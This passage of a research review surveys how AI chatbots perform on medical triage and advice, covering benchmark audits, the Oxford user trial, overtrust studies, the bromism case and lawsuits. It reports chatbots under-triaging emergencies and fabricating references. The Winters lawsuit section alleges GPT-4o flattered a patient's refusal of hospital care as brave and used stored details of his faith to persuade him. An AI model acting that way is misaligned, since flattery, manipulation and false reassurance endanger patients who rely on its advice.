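The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added test results. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as insurance. This produced 960 answers. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three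 physicians had set the correct level in advance.

It did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the least and most urgent ones. Of the patients who could have stayed at home, it sent 64.8 per cent to a doctor, and in 33 of 64 emergency answers it said the patient could wait a day or two. In one asthma case, its answer identified carbon dioxide building up in the patient's blood as an early sign of failing ventilation, but then pointed out that the man was "still speaking in full sentences". In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of its 128 answers underestimated the urgency. Ramaswamy and colleagues infer that it recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is developing.

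Healthcare Brew's report on the study (2026) noted OpenAI's standing disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues had already answered that defence in their paper, arguing that millions of people use such tools to decide whether to seek care despite the disclaimer.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) raised a more serious challenge in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The 64 emergency answers come from only four written cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The prompt also required ChatGPT Health to pick a letter and barred it from asking questions, which is not how people use chatbots.

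Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 original cases, without the 16 variations, to six general-purpose models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the same four emergencies the under-triage rate depended heavily on the format:

- 17 per cent with the original prompt, word for word
- 50 per cent when the case was in a patient's own words and the model could answer freely
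- 21 per cent when the case was in a patient's own words but the model had to reply with one letter

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, also scored the free answers. They had placed every miss in the "24 to 48 hours" category. The models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results to check his glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The four-level scale has no category for that advice. A physician who reviewed 23 of the answers without seeing the scores rated 20 as safe.

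This is a strong objection to quoting 52 per cent as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT Health handles them safely. On the asthma case with test results, the six models chose the emergency department every time they were given the original prompt. ChatGPT Health, given the same prompt and its variants, sent the patient there in only 3 of 16 answers. The answer format can't account for that gap. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they accept that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored.

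The doctors disagree about the asthma case without test results, in which the patient has used his inhaler four times without relief. Ramaswamy and colleagues class it as an emergency, but the physician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought other views were also defensible. The six models chose the emergency department in 4 of 12 answers to the original prompt and almost never in the other formats.

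Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health inconsistently showed its banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. In one test case, a 27-year-old man said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 variants when he gave only his symptoms, but in none when the case also included normal blood results.

### Why the rates disagree

The share of bad answers in these studies ranges from 3 to 50 per cent. Much of the variation arises because the studies asked different kinds of questions. Questions designed to provoke misinformation will produce more of it than common searches, and neither kind is a random sample of what people ask.

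Graders also differ in strictness. The most extreme example is disclaimers. An earlier study of hepatitis B questions found them in only 10.8 to 13.1 per cent of ChatGPT's answers, while *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* found a disclaimer or a referral in 99 per cent of answers from later models. The later study attributes part of the difference to its broader definition. Clinicians using the same definition don't always agree either. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians rated the safety of advice that health workers had written with and without help from GPT. Their agreement was between 0.44 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Such disagreement matters most for the studies by Draelos and colleagues and by Penn State, where only one doctor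 graded each answer.

ChatGPT-5.5 made major safety errors in five of 150 answers (3.3 per cent), which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 1 and 8 per cent. When Xiao and colleagues asked every question again about ten days later, ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94.0 per cent of the questions and Grok 4.1 to 84.7 per cent, so a Grok user had roughly a one in seven chance of getting materially different advice on another day.

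Most researchers also reach the model differently from the public, through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a program send thousands of questions directly. The public uses an app, where the company adds its own instructions and sometimes the user's earlier conversations. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 by both routes, three times each, and later to ChatGPT Health running GPT-5.3.

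The medical content and the levels of care mentioned differed only slightly between the API and the consumer versions, but the models' behaviour towards the user differed much more. GPT-5.3 asked for further information in 54 per cent of its answers through the API, 76 per cent in ChatGPT and 91 per cent in ChatGPT Health. GPT-5.4 showed the reverse pattern, asking in 77 per cent of its answers through the API and 52 per cent in the app. Failing to ask was the most common fault in late 2024, so a test through the API could make a model look better or worse than the version people use, and only testing both would show which. Pu and colleagues did not grade the answers for correctness, so their study can't show how much error rates differ. They want regulators to make companies give researchers access to the consumer versions at scale.

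Even by the same route, two answers from GPT-5.4 to the same question had on average only 17 to 18 per cent of their cited web pages in common. The pages one person checks may therefore not be cited in the answer another person gets.

Many published error rates describe models that few people still use. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched the medical literature from January 2023 to June 2026 and found that the average time between the release of the newest model a study named and the study's publication grew from about four months to about eighteen. Of the randomised trials that named a model, 62 per cent tested a family that its developer had stopped updating, and half did not specify the version. The researchers blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials, because trials of current model families lagged no further behind than other studies did. The version of ChatGPT tested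 in the BMJ Open study was more than three years old when the study appeared in April 2026.

### How far the rates have fallen

Progress is easiest to measure when old and new models answer the same questions. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* tested earlier models this way, using 376 prompts that clinicians, students and engineers had written to expose faults. GPT-3.5 gave inappropriate answers 25.8 per cent of the time, GPT-4 16 per cent and the later GPT-4o 20.4 per cent. Although GPT-4 and GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 overall, more than a fifth of the answers that GPT-3.5 had got right were wrong in one of its successors.

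The comparison since then is rougher. Doctors judged 13.5 per cent of GPT-4o's answers unsafe in late 2024, and found major safety errors in 3.3 per cent of ChatGPT-5.5's in July 2026, an apparent fall of three-quarters. The later test had many more emergencies, which should have made it harder, but "major safety error" probably covers fewer answers than "any part could cause harm". The dosing test by Kousar and colleagues, which kept its questions the same, found that approvals of prohibited doses fell by about two-thirds between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra. Serious errors by OpenAI's models have probably fallen by more than half in under two years. The improvement isn't uniform across companies, since Grok 4.1's rate of 10.0 per cent in 2026 is twice the unsafe rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, though on harder questions.

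The errors that remain are mostly omissions, which are hard for a patient to notice because everything on the screen may be true. ICT&Health's *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions* (2026) reports on NOHARM, an international project that evaluates the clinical safety of models. Even leading models risked severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of NOHARM's cases, and 76.6 per cent of the errors were omissions, such as failing to order a test or ask about a symptom.

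Some newer models still invent references. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* tested the models on questions about this common skin condition and found that ChatGPT fabricated between 18.2 and 50.0 per cent of its references, and DeepSeek between 10.0 and 58.3 per cent. Claude gave no specific references for 70 per cent of the questions.

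Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't help much in spotting unsafe advice. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) had each chatbot rate its confidence along with its advice. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6 per cent of all ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

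## What happens when members of the public ask a model what is wrong with them?

In most tests of medical accuracy, researchers write the question and experts grade the reply. People who feel ill must decide for themselves which symptoms to mention, then make sense of the answer and act on it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this whole process with 1,298 UK adults in an Oxford-led trial between August and October 2024. They published the results in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The models did well when given the cases directly. But people who used the same models were no better than people without them at deciding where to seek care, and worse at working out what might be wrong.

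### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about fairly common conditions, ranging from a cold and hay fever to gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and a bleed around the brain. Each described a patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included irrelevant details so that participants had to work out which ones mattered. The doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed which of five courses of action was right for each: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case.

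The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chat window running a different model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Each person handled up to two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses.

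Participants chose a disposition and named every condition they thought relevant. A disposition counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' choice. The list counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the doctors' list, with some allowance for spelling and no penalty for wrong guesses. The researchers also gave the scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

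| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3 per cent. Participants using them named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2 per cent, whichever model they had.

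The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of the people using models. Its success rate works out at a little under half. It was also better at naming the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags. The four groups did not differ significantly on disposition. About 43 per cent of all disposition choices were right, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

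The fall from 94.9 per cent to about a third probably overstates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models, compared with the models answering alone. One correct condition was enough to score, so a model that lists five or six possibilities will match the doctors' list more often than a person who writes down one. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Disposition is the fairer comparison because it allows only one choice, and the gap there is much smaller. For Llama 3 it was not statistically significant.

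### Where the information was lost

Some of the loss happened before the model answered. The researchers closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the information needed to identify the condition, and in seven of those the user mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, any of which could have pointed to gallstones.

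A doctor would have asked about the details that participants left out. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is largely why doctors interview them. Some participants also narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invite a yes or no. One participant deliberately withheld a detail to test the model's suggestions against it later.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, roughly twice as often as participants named one. When participants failed to name a relevant condition, the model had more often mentioned one than not. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0 per cent of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models'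 suggestions at random.

Blaming the users for this would be unfair, because someone without medical training who reads that a pain might be indigestion, gallstones or a strained muscle has little basis for choosing. If there is a good reason to favour one of them, the model's reply needs to make it clear. The trial doesn't show why the control group did better. One reason may be that an NHS page describes a single condition and its typical symptoms, which readers can compare with their own, while a chatbot makes that comparison for them from whatever they typed.

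The models also made mistakes. Two participants using GPT-4o were given the scenario about a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly told one of them to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. But only one participant said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed and may account for the different advice. The advice to rest in a dark room was still wrong. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, so the symptoms that both participants reported were reason enough to send them to hospital, or at least to ask how the headache had started. The case therefore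 combines both problems, because the other participant left out a detail they had no reason to know was important, and the model gave reassuring advice without asking about it.

Some errors were stranger, as when a model recommended a partial US phone number and then the Australian emergency line to a participant in the UK. In two other conversations, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Twice, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Some users corrected a model's errors. One who had the kidney stone scenario pointed out that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms, and went on to reach the right conclusion.

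### Could cheaper tests have predicted this?

Testing 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so developers would like a substitute. Bean and colleagues tried two. For the first, they gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with the results of the people who had used it. The scores were largely unrelated to the participants' results. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20 per cent on the matching scenario.

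They also replaced the participants with another language model told to act as a patient without medical knowledge, which is a common way to make a benchmark conversational. The simulated patients did much better than the humans, naming a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases and choosing the right disposition in 57.3 per cent. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they got the disposition right either every time or never. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients was only weakly related to how hard it was for real people when choosing a disposition, and unrelated when naming conditions. The trouble in the trial came partly from unclear or irrelevant messages, which a model playing a patient doesn't write.

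### Does the result hold for newer models?

Participants in the Oxford trial were paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, with a full description of the case in front of them. Real patients might do worse because they are frightened or in pain and have no written description of their symptoms, or better because they have a much stronger reason to keep asking questions. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a search engine works well. A model may be more useful for a rare disease whose name the patient has never heard.

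All three models date from 2024. Few search engines showed AI summaries when the trial ran, but a control group today would also be reading model-written text. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

There is some reason to think they would. Much of the first loss in the trial came from models that didn't ask for missing details, whereas ChatGPT Health nearly always asked for more information in the audit by Pu and colleagues. Asking would help most if the questions came before the advice and covered the right things.

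Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* that people get into difficulty before they have a question a doctor could use. A person starts with something vague, or with a mistaken theory about what is wrong, and somebody has to turn it into a clinical problem. Hua and colleagues call this the "preformulation gap". Doctors close it by taking a history, and a classic 1975 study suggests how much that achieves. For 66 of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the history agreed with the one finally accepted.

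On 9 July 2026 the researchers typed "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" into ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5 Instant. The imagined patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection because of not eating. Vomiting in that situation may be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, which needs urgent treatment. The reply listed the symptoms of food poisoning and recommended small sips of fluid and foods such as toast and bananas. It then listed warning signs and ended with four questions, including one about major medical conditions. A patient who felt too sick to read past the advice on food and drink would have learned only how to manage food poisoning.

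Later that month they ran four such cases through the APIs of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using models close to those behind the companies' chatbots. Nine of the 12 first replies included self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. The exceptions were the three replies to "chest hurt", which contained emergency warnings and questions, so the fault appeared mainly when the opening message sounded harmless. In the vomiting case, none of the first replies included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines.

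The researchers then gave the models a short instruction to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before offering advice. The number of first replies that opened with self-care fell from nine to none, but the models still didn't ask the question that mattered most. In further runs, a simulated patient revealed only what the model asked about. The patient eventually mentioned skipping insulin anyway, but before then diabetes had come up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The models did better on a case of calf pain that suggested a blood clot. The patient's long car journey came up in all six of those conversations.

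Once patients had revealed the decisive facts, every model identified the danger. Without the instruction, the models also corrected 8 of the 9 unsafe plans that patients announced. The exception was "im foing to drink and sleep", which OpenAI's model interpreted as a plan to drink water.

This is a small demonstration, with four invented cases and one run for each model and condition. It had no human comparison, so it can't show whether a nurse on a telephone line would have asked about diabetes sooner. The ChatGPT reply did tell people with significant underlying conditions to seek urgent care, so it would have given the right advice to a patient who read that far. The demonstration also relied partly on a simulated patient, a method that predicted human behaviour poorly in the Oxford study. Hua and colleagues accept that their cases don't show that chatbots usually miss emergencies. The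 cases do show that models in July 2026 could still respond to a vague message in the way that deprived participants of information in 2024, and that better instructions only partly fixed the problem.

### A trial with people preparing to see a doctor

The largest test with real health concerns covers an easier task. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied US adults who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment. The researchers, who work at Google, ran the trial in the Google Health app between 19 November 2025 and 15 May 2026.

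All participants talked to the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only its hidden instructions differed. The control version had minimal instructions to answer health questions, keep a summary for the visit, and give no diagnoses or treatment recommendations. The other version followed a set procedure. It asked about the person's symptoms and history, explained what was likely to happen at the appointment, answered general questions, suggested topics to raise, and wrote a summary. Some participants got a more concise form of this version, but the two forms performed similarly and the researchers combined their results.

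| | Structured version | Minimal version |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians rated the preparation comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinicians rated it well matched to the patient's situation | 98.9% | 90.4% |
| Participants felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Participants felt confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |
| Participants were satisfied | 74.0% | 62.0% |

The clinicians, who didn't know how the study was designed, gave both versions similarly high ratings for medical safety. The model was the same throughout, so the procedure must have produced the improvement. That fits the Oxford results, where the models had the knowledge but the conversation failed.

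Everybody in the trial used a chatbot, so it does not show that a chatbot prepares people better than a leaflet, a search engine or nothing at all. It also provides little evidence about people who gave up. Of the 5,960 people who enrolled, 1,656 started a conversation and 802 had one that met the criteria for analysis. They abandoned about 42 per cent of those conversations before completing the preparation, and clinicians reviewed only the completed ones. Two weeks later, 95 conversations had a follow-up survey, 22 of them from the control group, which is too few to say much about whether the appointments went better.

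The participants may also be more comfortable with technology than the average patient, since they had all agreed to try an AI tool in a health app. Other work with real patients has the same bias. *More than Decision Support* (2026), which followed 25 people in China through their medical visits, recruited only people who already used language models for their health.

The difference in task matters more than any of these limits. Someone preparing for an appointment will soon see a doctor, who can correct a wrong idea, whereas participants in the Oxford trial had to decide whether they needed a doctor at all. The two trials are consistent with a model being safe and useful for the first purpose but unreliable for the second.

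### Do people notice when the advice is bad?

Wrong answers do more harm when readers trust them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers. A language model wrote the rest, and physicians sorted those into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants couldn't reliably tell the model's answers from the doctors'. They rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and said they would be inclined to follow them.

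These participants weren't ill, and saying they would follow the advice did not commit them to anything. Some of them might have asked a relative or a pharmacist before acting. Still, the result makes it hard to rely on readers as the last safeguard, and the Oxford trial supports this conclusion. Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they had done no better on disposition and worse at identifying conditions. Two participants seem to have judged the model as they would a person when asked to justify their choices. One wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

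In the same trial, participants were more confident on average about correct dispositions than about wrong ones, which suggests they had some ability to detect errors. But user satisfaction is a poor measure of quality. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between participants' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. A company that tunes its chatbot to please users can't assume that clinicians would see an improvement.

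### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best documented injury involves a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing his neighbour was poisoning him. Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) report in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* that he had no psychiatric history. Within a day of admission he was hearing and seeing things that weren't there. He tried to escape, and the hospital detained him for psychiatric care.

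His blood tests seemed to show far too much chloride, but bromide can cause a falsely high chloride reading. After consulting poison control specialists, the doctors suspected bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

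As he recovered, the man explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He decided to remove the chloride instead. He read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after leaving.

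The doctors never saw the conversation, so they don't know what the man asked or what ChatGPT answered. They think he used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and that the answer probably concerned some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning, and it didn't ask why they wanted to know. The answer the man received may have been reasonable as chemistry, but it became dangerous because he was planning his diet and the model either didn't know that or didn't take it into account.

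OpenAI pointed to its terms of service when asked about the case, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. The terms include OpenAI's usual disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment.

### A lawsuit over a blood clot

On 22 July 2026, the day before OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to US adults, a former pastor from Florida named Scott Winters sued the company in San Francisco. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he had seen several doctors about a series of health problems since 2022 and felt they had dismissed him. The complaint alleges that he began asking GPT-4o about his health in 2024, and that by early 2025 it was suggesting doses of supplements.

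In June 2025 he became so dizzy that he had to stop in the middle of a sermon. Emergency staff examined him and said he appeared stable. According to the complaint, GPT-4o then told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner and limit his movement. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it allegedly praised his choice as "incredibly brave". On 13 July he had a massive pulmonary embolism, with clots in both lungs. His lawyers say that hours earlier he had mentioned tenderness in his groin, which GPT-4o described as "not something dangerous".

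According to the complaint, doctors attributed the embolism to his lack of movement and thought that smaller clots might have caused the earlier symptoms. One doctor wrote in his notes, "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia". If this is right, GPT-4o missed the real danger and gave advice that made it worse.

These are one side's allegations, and Winters's lawyers chose which of several hundred messages to quote. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). A court would also have to consider that emergency staff had seen him in June without finding a clot, and that he might have stayed in his recliner anyway, since standing up made him dizzy.

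The case does raise the possibility that a chatbot's warnings may fade over months of use, which the experiments above could not have detected. His lawyers say that GPT-4o regularly told him to consult a professional at first, but did so less and less as the conversations went on. They also say that it used what it had stored about his faith to make its advice more persuasive. In the Oxford trial, people had short conversations with a model that knew nothing about them, and most tests of accuracy stop after a single reply. If warnings do fade, those tests would make a chatbot look safer than it is for the people who rely on it most.

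In May 2026, the family of a college student who died of an overdose sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had recommended the combination of drugs he took (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, 2026).

### What a single case can show

A well-documented case can prove that a kind of harm is possible. The bromide report, for example, showed that someone could poison himself by acting on a chatbot's answer. Cases also help researchers decide what to test. The doctors in the bromide case asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question and got a similar answer, which is better evidence about that model than the patient's recollection.

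Such cases can't show how often chatbot advice leads to harm, however many there are. ChatGPT has so many users with health questions that some would come to serious harm even if its advice were excellent. Doctors write up unusual patients and lawyers take on badly injured ones, so the published cases are the dramatic ones. Many other cases must go unrecorded, because a patient who stays at home too long and dies of a heart attack may leave no sign that a chatbot had reassured him.

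Single cases are also weak evidence about cause. Whether ChatGPT harmed the man with bromism depends on what he would have done without it. He had already decided to remove chloride from his diet and was looking for a way to do it, and he might have found bromide on a chemistry website. The Oxford trial could address this kind of question because it had a control group, though nobody in it could be harmed.

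The same caution applies to stories in which a chatbot helps. Bean and colleagues note that accounts of patients who correctly diagnosed themselves with a language model are now common, and cite a news report about a child who saw 17 doctors for chronic pain before ChatGPT identified the cause. Such stories show that a chatbot can help someone find the right diagnosis, but not how many people get a wrong one.

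Most cases are probably not clear injuries or clear successes. A doctor training at Johns Hopkins describes one in Biomedical Odyssey, the medical school's blog. A patient had asked a chatbot about a mildly abnormal test result and received a dramatic recommendation that the result didn't justify. The patient believed it but brought it to the doctor before acting on it. The advice was bad, but it got the patient to look at the results and ask about them. A count of injuries or successes would not have included this case.

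## Should general-purpose models give diagnoses or treatment advice at all?

Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, faults ChatGPT for not answering questions with questions, as doctors do all day. He also understands why patients use it. "In many cases, the alternative is either bad or nothing," he says in Advisory Board's *People are relying on AI chatbots for health advice*. Whether people think chatbots should give diagnoses or treatment advice tends to depend on whether they stress the chatbots' faults or the lack of good alternatives. Many doctors would let chatbots do this only within limits.

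### Who holds which view

Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatology researcher at Stanford, and her colleagues come close to saying that general-purpose models should not give diagnoses or treatment advice. They write that "even highly accurate models are not a substitute for professional medical advice", a warning Morton quotes in *AI chatbots aren't giving patients safety warnings for imaging exams*. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she sees commercial chatbots as one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. The case against such advice is that patients can't easily spot the errors, nobody examines the patient, and nobody is accountable for the result.

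In January 2026 Marty Makary, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), favored a permissive approach to tools that simply provide information, such as ChatGPT or Google, saying "we're not going to outrun that lion". He thought one inaccurate result was no reason to shut a product down, and that the agency should promote such products while guarding against major safety concerns, according to MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*. *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, an opinion article by a contributing writer on the website of the advocacy group Free the People, goes further and argues for letting companies "freely compete to create the safest product".

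Another argument for allowing it is the shortage of care. A commentary in Annals of Internal Medicine, summarised in GMJ News' *Why Patients Turn to AI Chatbots for Health Advice* (2026), attributes patients' growing reliance on chatbots to poor access to care, not just a liking for technology. That explains the demand, but it doesn't show that chatbots meet it well.

Adam Rodman, an internist and AI researcher in Boston, thinks chatbots can help patients understand their conditions and can suggest treatments their doctors haven't considered, but that nobody should act on an AI second opinion without talking to a health professional. Kenny Lin, a family doctor, accepts low-stakes uses such as translating jargon and preparing for a visit, but argues in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* that for diagnosis and triage, chatbots must get much better at asking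 questions. *AI in Medicine*, a post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, argues that health chatbots already meet the legal definition of a medical device and that the FDA should regulate them as such.

### How good is the case for a ban?

The argument about hidden errors is the best of the three. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, readers trusted inaccurate answers about as much as doctors' answers, and most of the remaining errors in newer models are omissions, which leave nothing on the screen to notice. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA also asks whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

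Chatbots can't physically examine patients, but this is a weaker objection than it first seems. Nurses on telephone lines can't either, so they ask questions, and in the 1975 study of outpatients, the referral letter and the patient's history were usually enough for the right diagnosis. A chatbot could ask questions too, so this objection should weaken as models learn to take a history. It will still hold where the answer depends on feeling an abdomen or looking into an ear.

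Accountability is a harder problem to solve by improving the model. A doctor who gives negligent advice can lose her licence. AI companies use their terms to push responsibility towards the user, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, thinks users do bear some of it. She says people have to understand that the machine is "definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser".

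Two lawsuits may show whether courts agree. One is the Winters case. The other was brought by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man who was in hospital with mental health problems last year. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. The suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California law, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. If that theory succeeds, someone will be held responsible for the result, but only after a patient has been harmed and has sued.

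These three objections don't quite justify a ban, because they all apply to a medical encyclopedia too, which can mislead readers, can't examine them and usually has a disclaimer at the front. But a reader can give a model her age and test results and get an explanation of what they mean, which an encyclopedia can't provide. The case for a ban is therefore strongest against personal advice and weak against general facts.

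### Compared with what?

Supporters of chatbots argue that many users have no doctor to ask, so a chatbot should be compared with a web search or with nothing. This is right for users who can't afford a doctor. But most people in KFF's poll who asked AI about their physical health followed up with a professional, so their alternative was a doctor, perhaps a few days later. A chatbot that wrongly reassures one of them may delay their care.

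The Oxford trial compared chatbots directly with search engines and found the chatbots no better, a less favourable result than supporters assume. The trial used 2024 models, and the argument that models keep improving is worth taking seriously, since serious errors by OpenAI's models have probably more than halved since then. But nobody has repeated the trial with a model from late 2026, so supporters are assuming that better answers will lead to better decisions by patients, even though the 2024 models' answers were already much better than those their users ended up with.

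The FDA's discussion paper suggests a third comparison for questions with no single correct answer. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it proposes judging a device against a panel of qualified clinicians or against "a median clinician in practice". This standard is sensible for a product sold as a substitute for a clinician, but it would be a strange reason to withhold help from someone who can't see a clinician at all.

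Refusing to answer can also harm users. A chatbot that declined every question about symptoms would not tell a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. Some users would turn to a less careful model or a forum instead. These harms are hard to measure because case reports don't cover warnings that a chatbot didn't give. They are an argument against refusing all questions about symptoms, but a much weaker argument against narrower refusals, such as declining to calculate a dose.

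### Average accuracy and rare disasters

Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a headache and ten of them have a dangerous condition. If the chatbot told everyone to rest and take paracetamol, it would be right 99 per cent of the time but miss all ten dangerous cases, so average accuracy isn't enough to judge whether it is safe.

The rate of severe errors can't settle the question alone either. A chatbot that sent all 1,000 people to hospital would miss nobody who needed to go, but it would fill the emergency department with people who didn't. The FDA's paper treats both sending too few people for care and sending too many as harms. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that sending too many can cause anxiety, waste resources and erode trust. ChatGPT Health made both kinds of mistake in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

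The useful comparison is between the number of dangerous cases missed with a chatbot and the number the same people would have missed without one. If four of ten people with dangerous conditions would have stayed at home without a chatbot and only two stay at home with one, the chatbot has done good overall. But those two may include someone who would have gone to the hospital if the chatbot hadn't told her not to worry.

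People disagree about whether chatbots' benefits to some patients can justify severe harm to others. Someone who cares only about totals will accept any net gain. Someone who thinks causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will want far more than a small net gain, and medicine has traditionally leaned this way. It accepts drugs that occasionally kill, but only after trials have measured the benefit, with a regulator watching for further deaths and a doctor deciding who should take them. General-purpose chatbots have none of these safeguards. Medicine can tolerate rare severe errors when somebody knows roughly how rare they are and can withdraw the product. The absence of these conditions is currently a better objection to chatbots than the fact that they make such errors.

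### A headache in three questions

Much of the debate assumes that a chatbot can give information without giving a diagnosis. An invented example shows how difficult that is.

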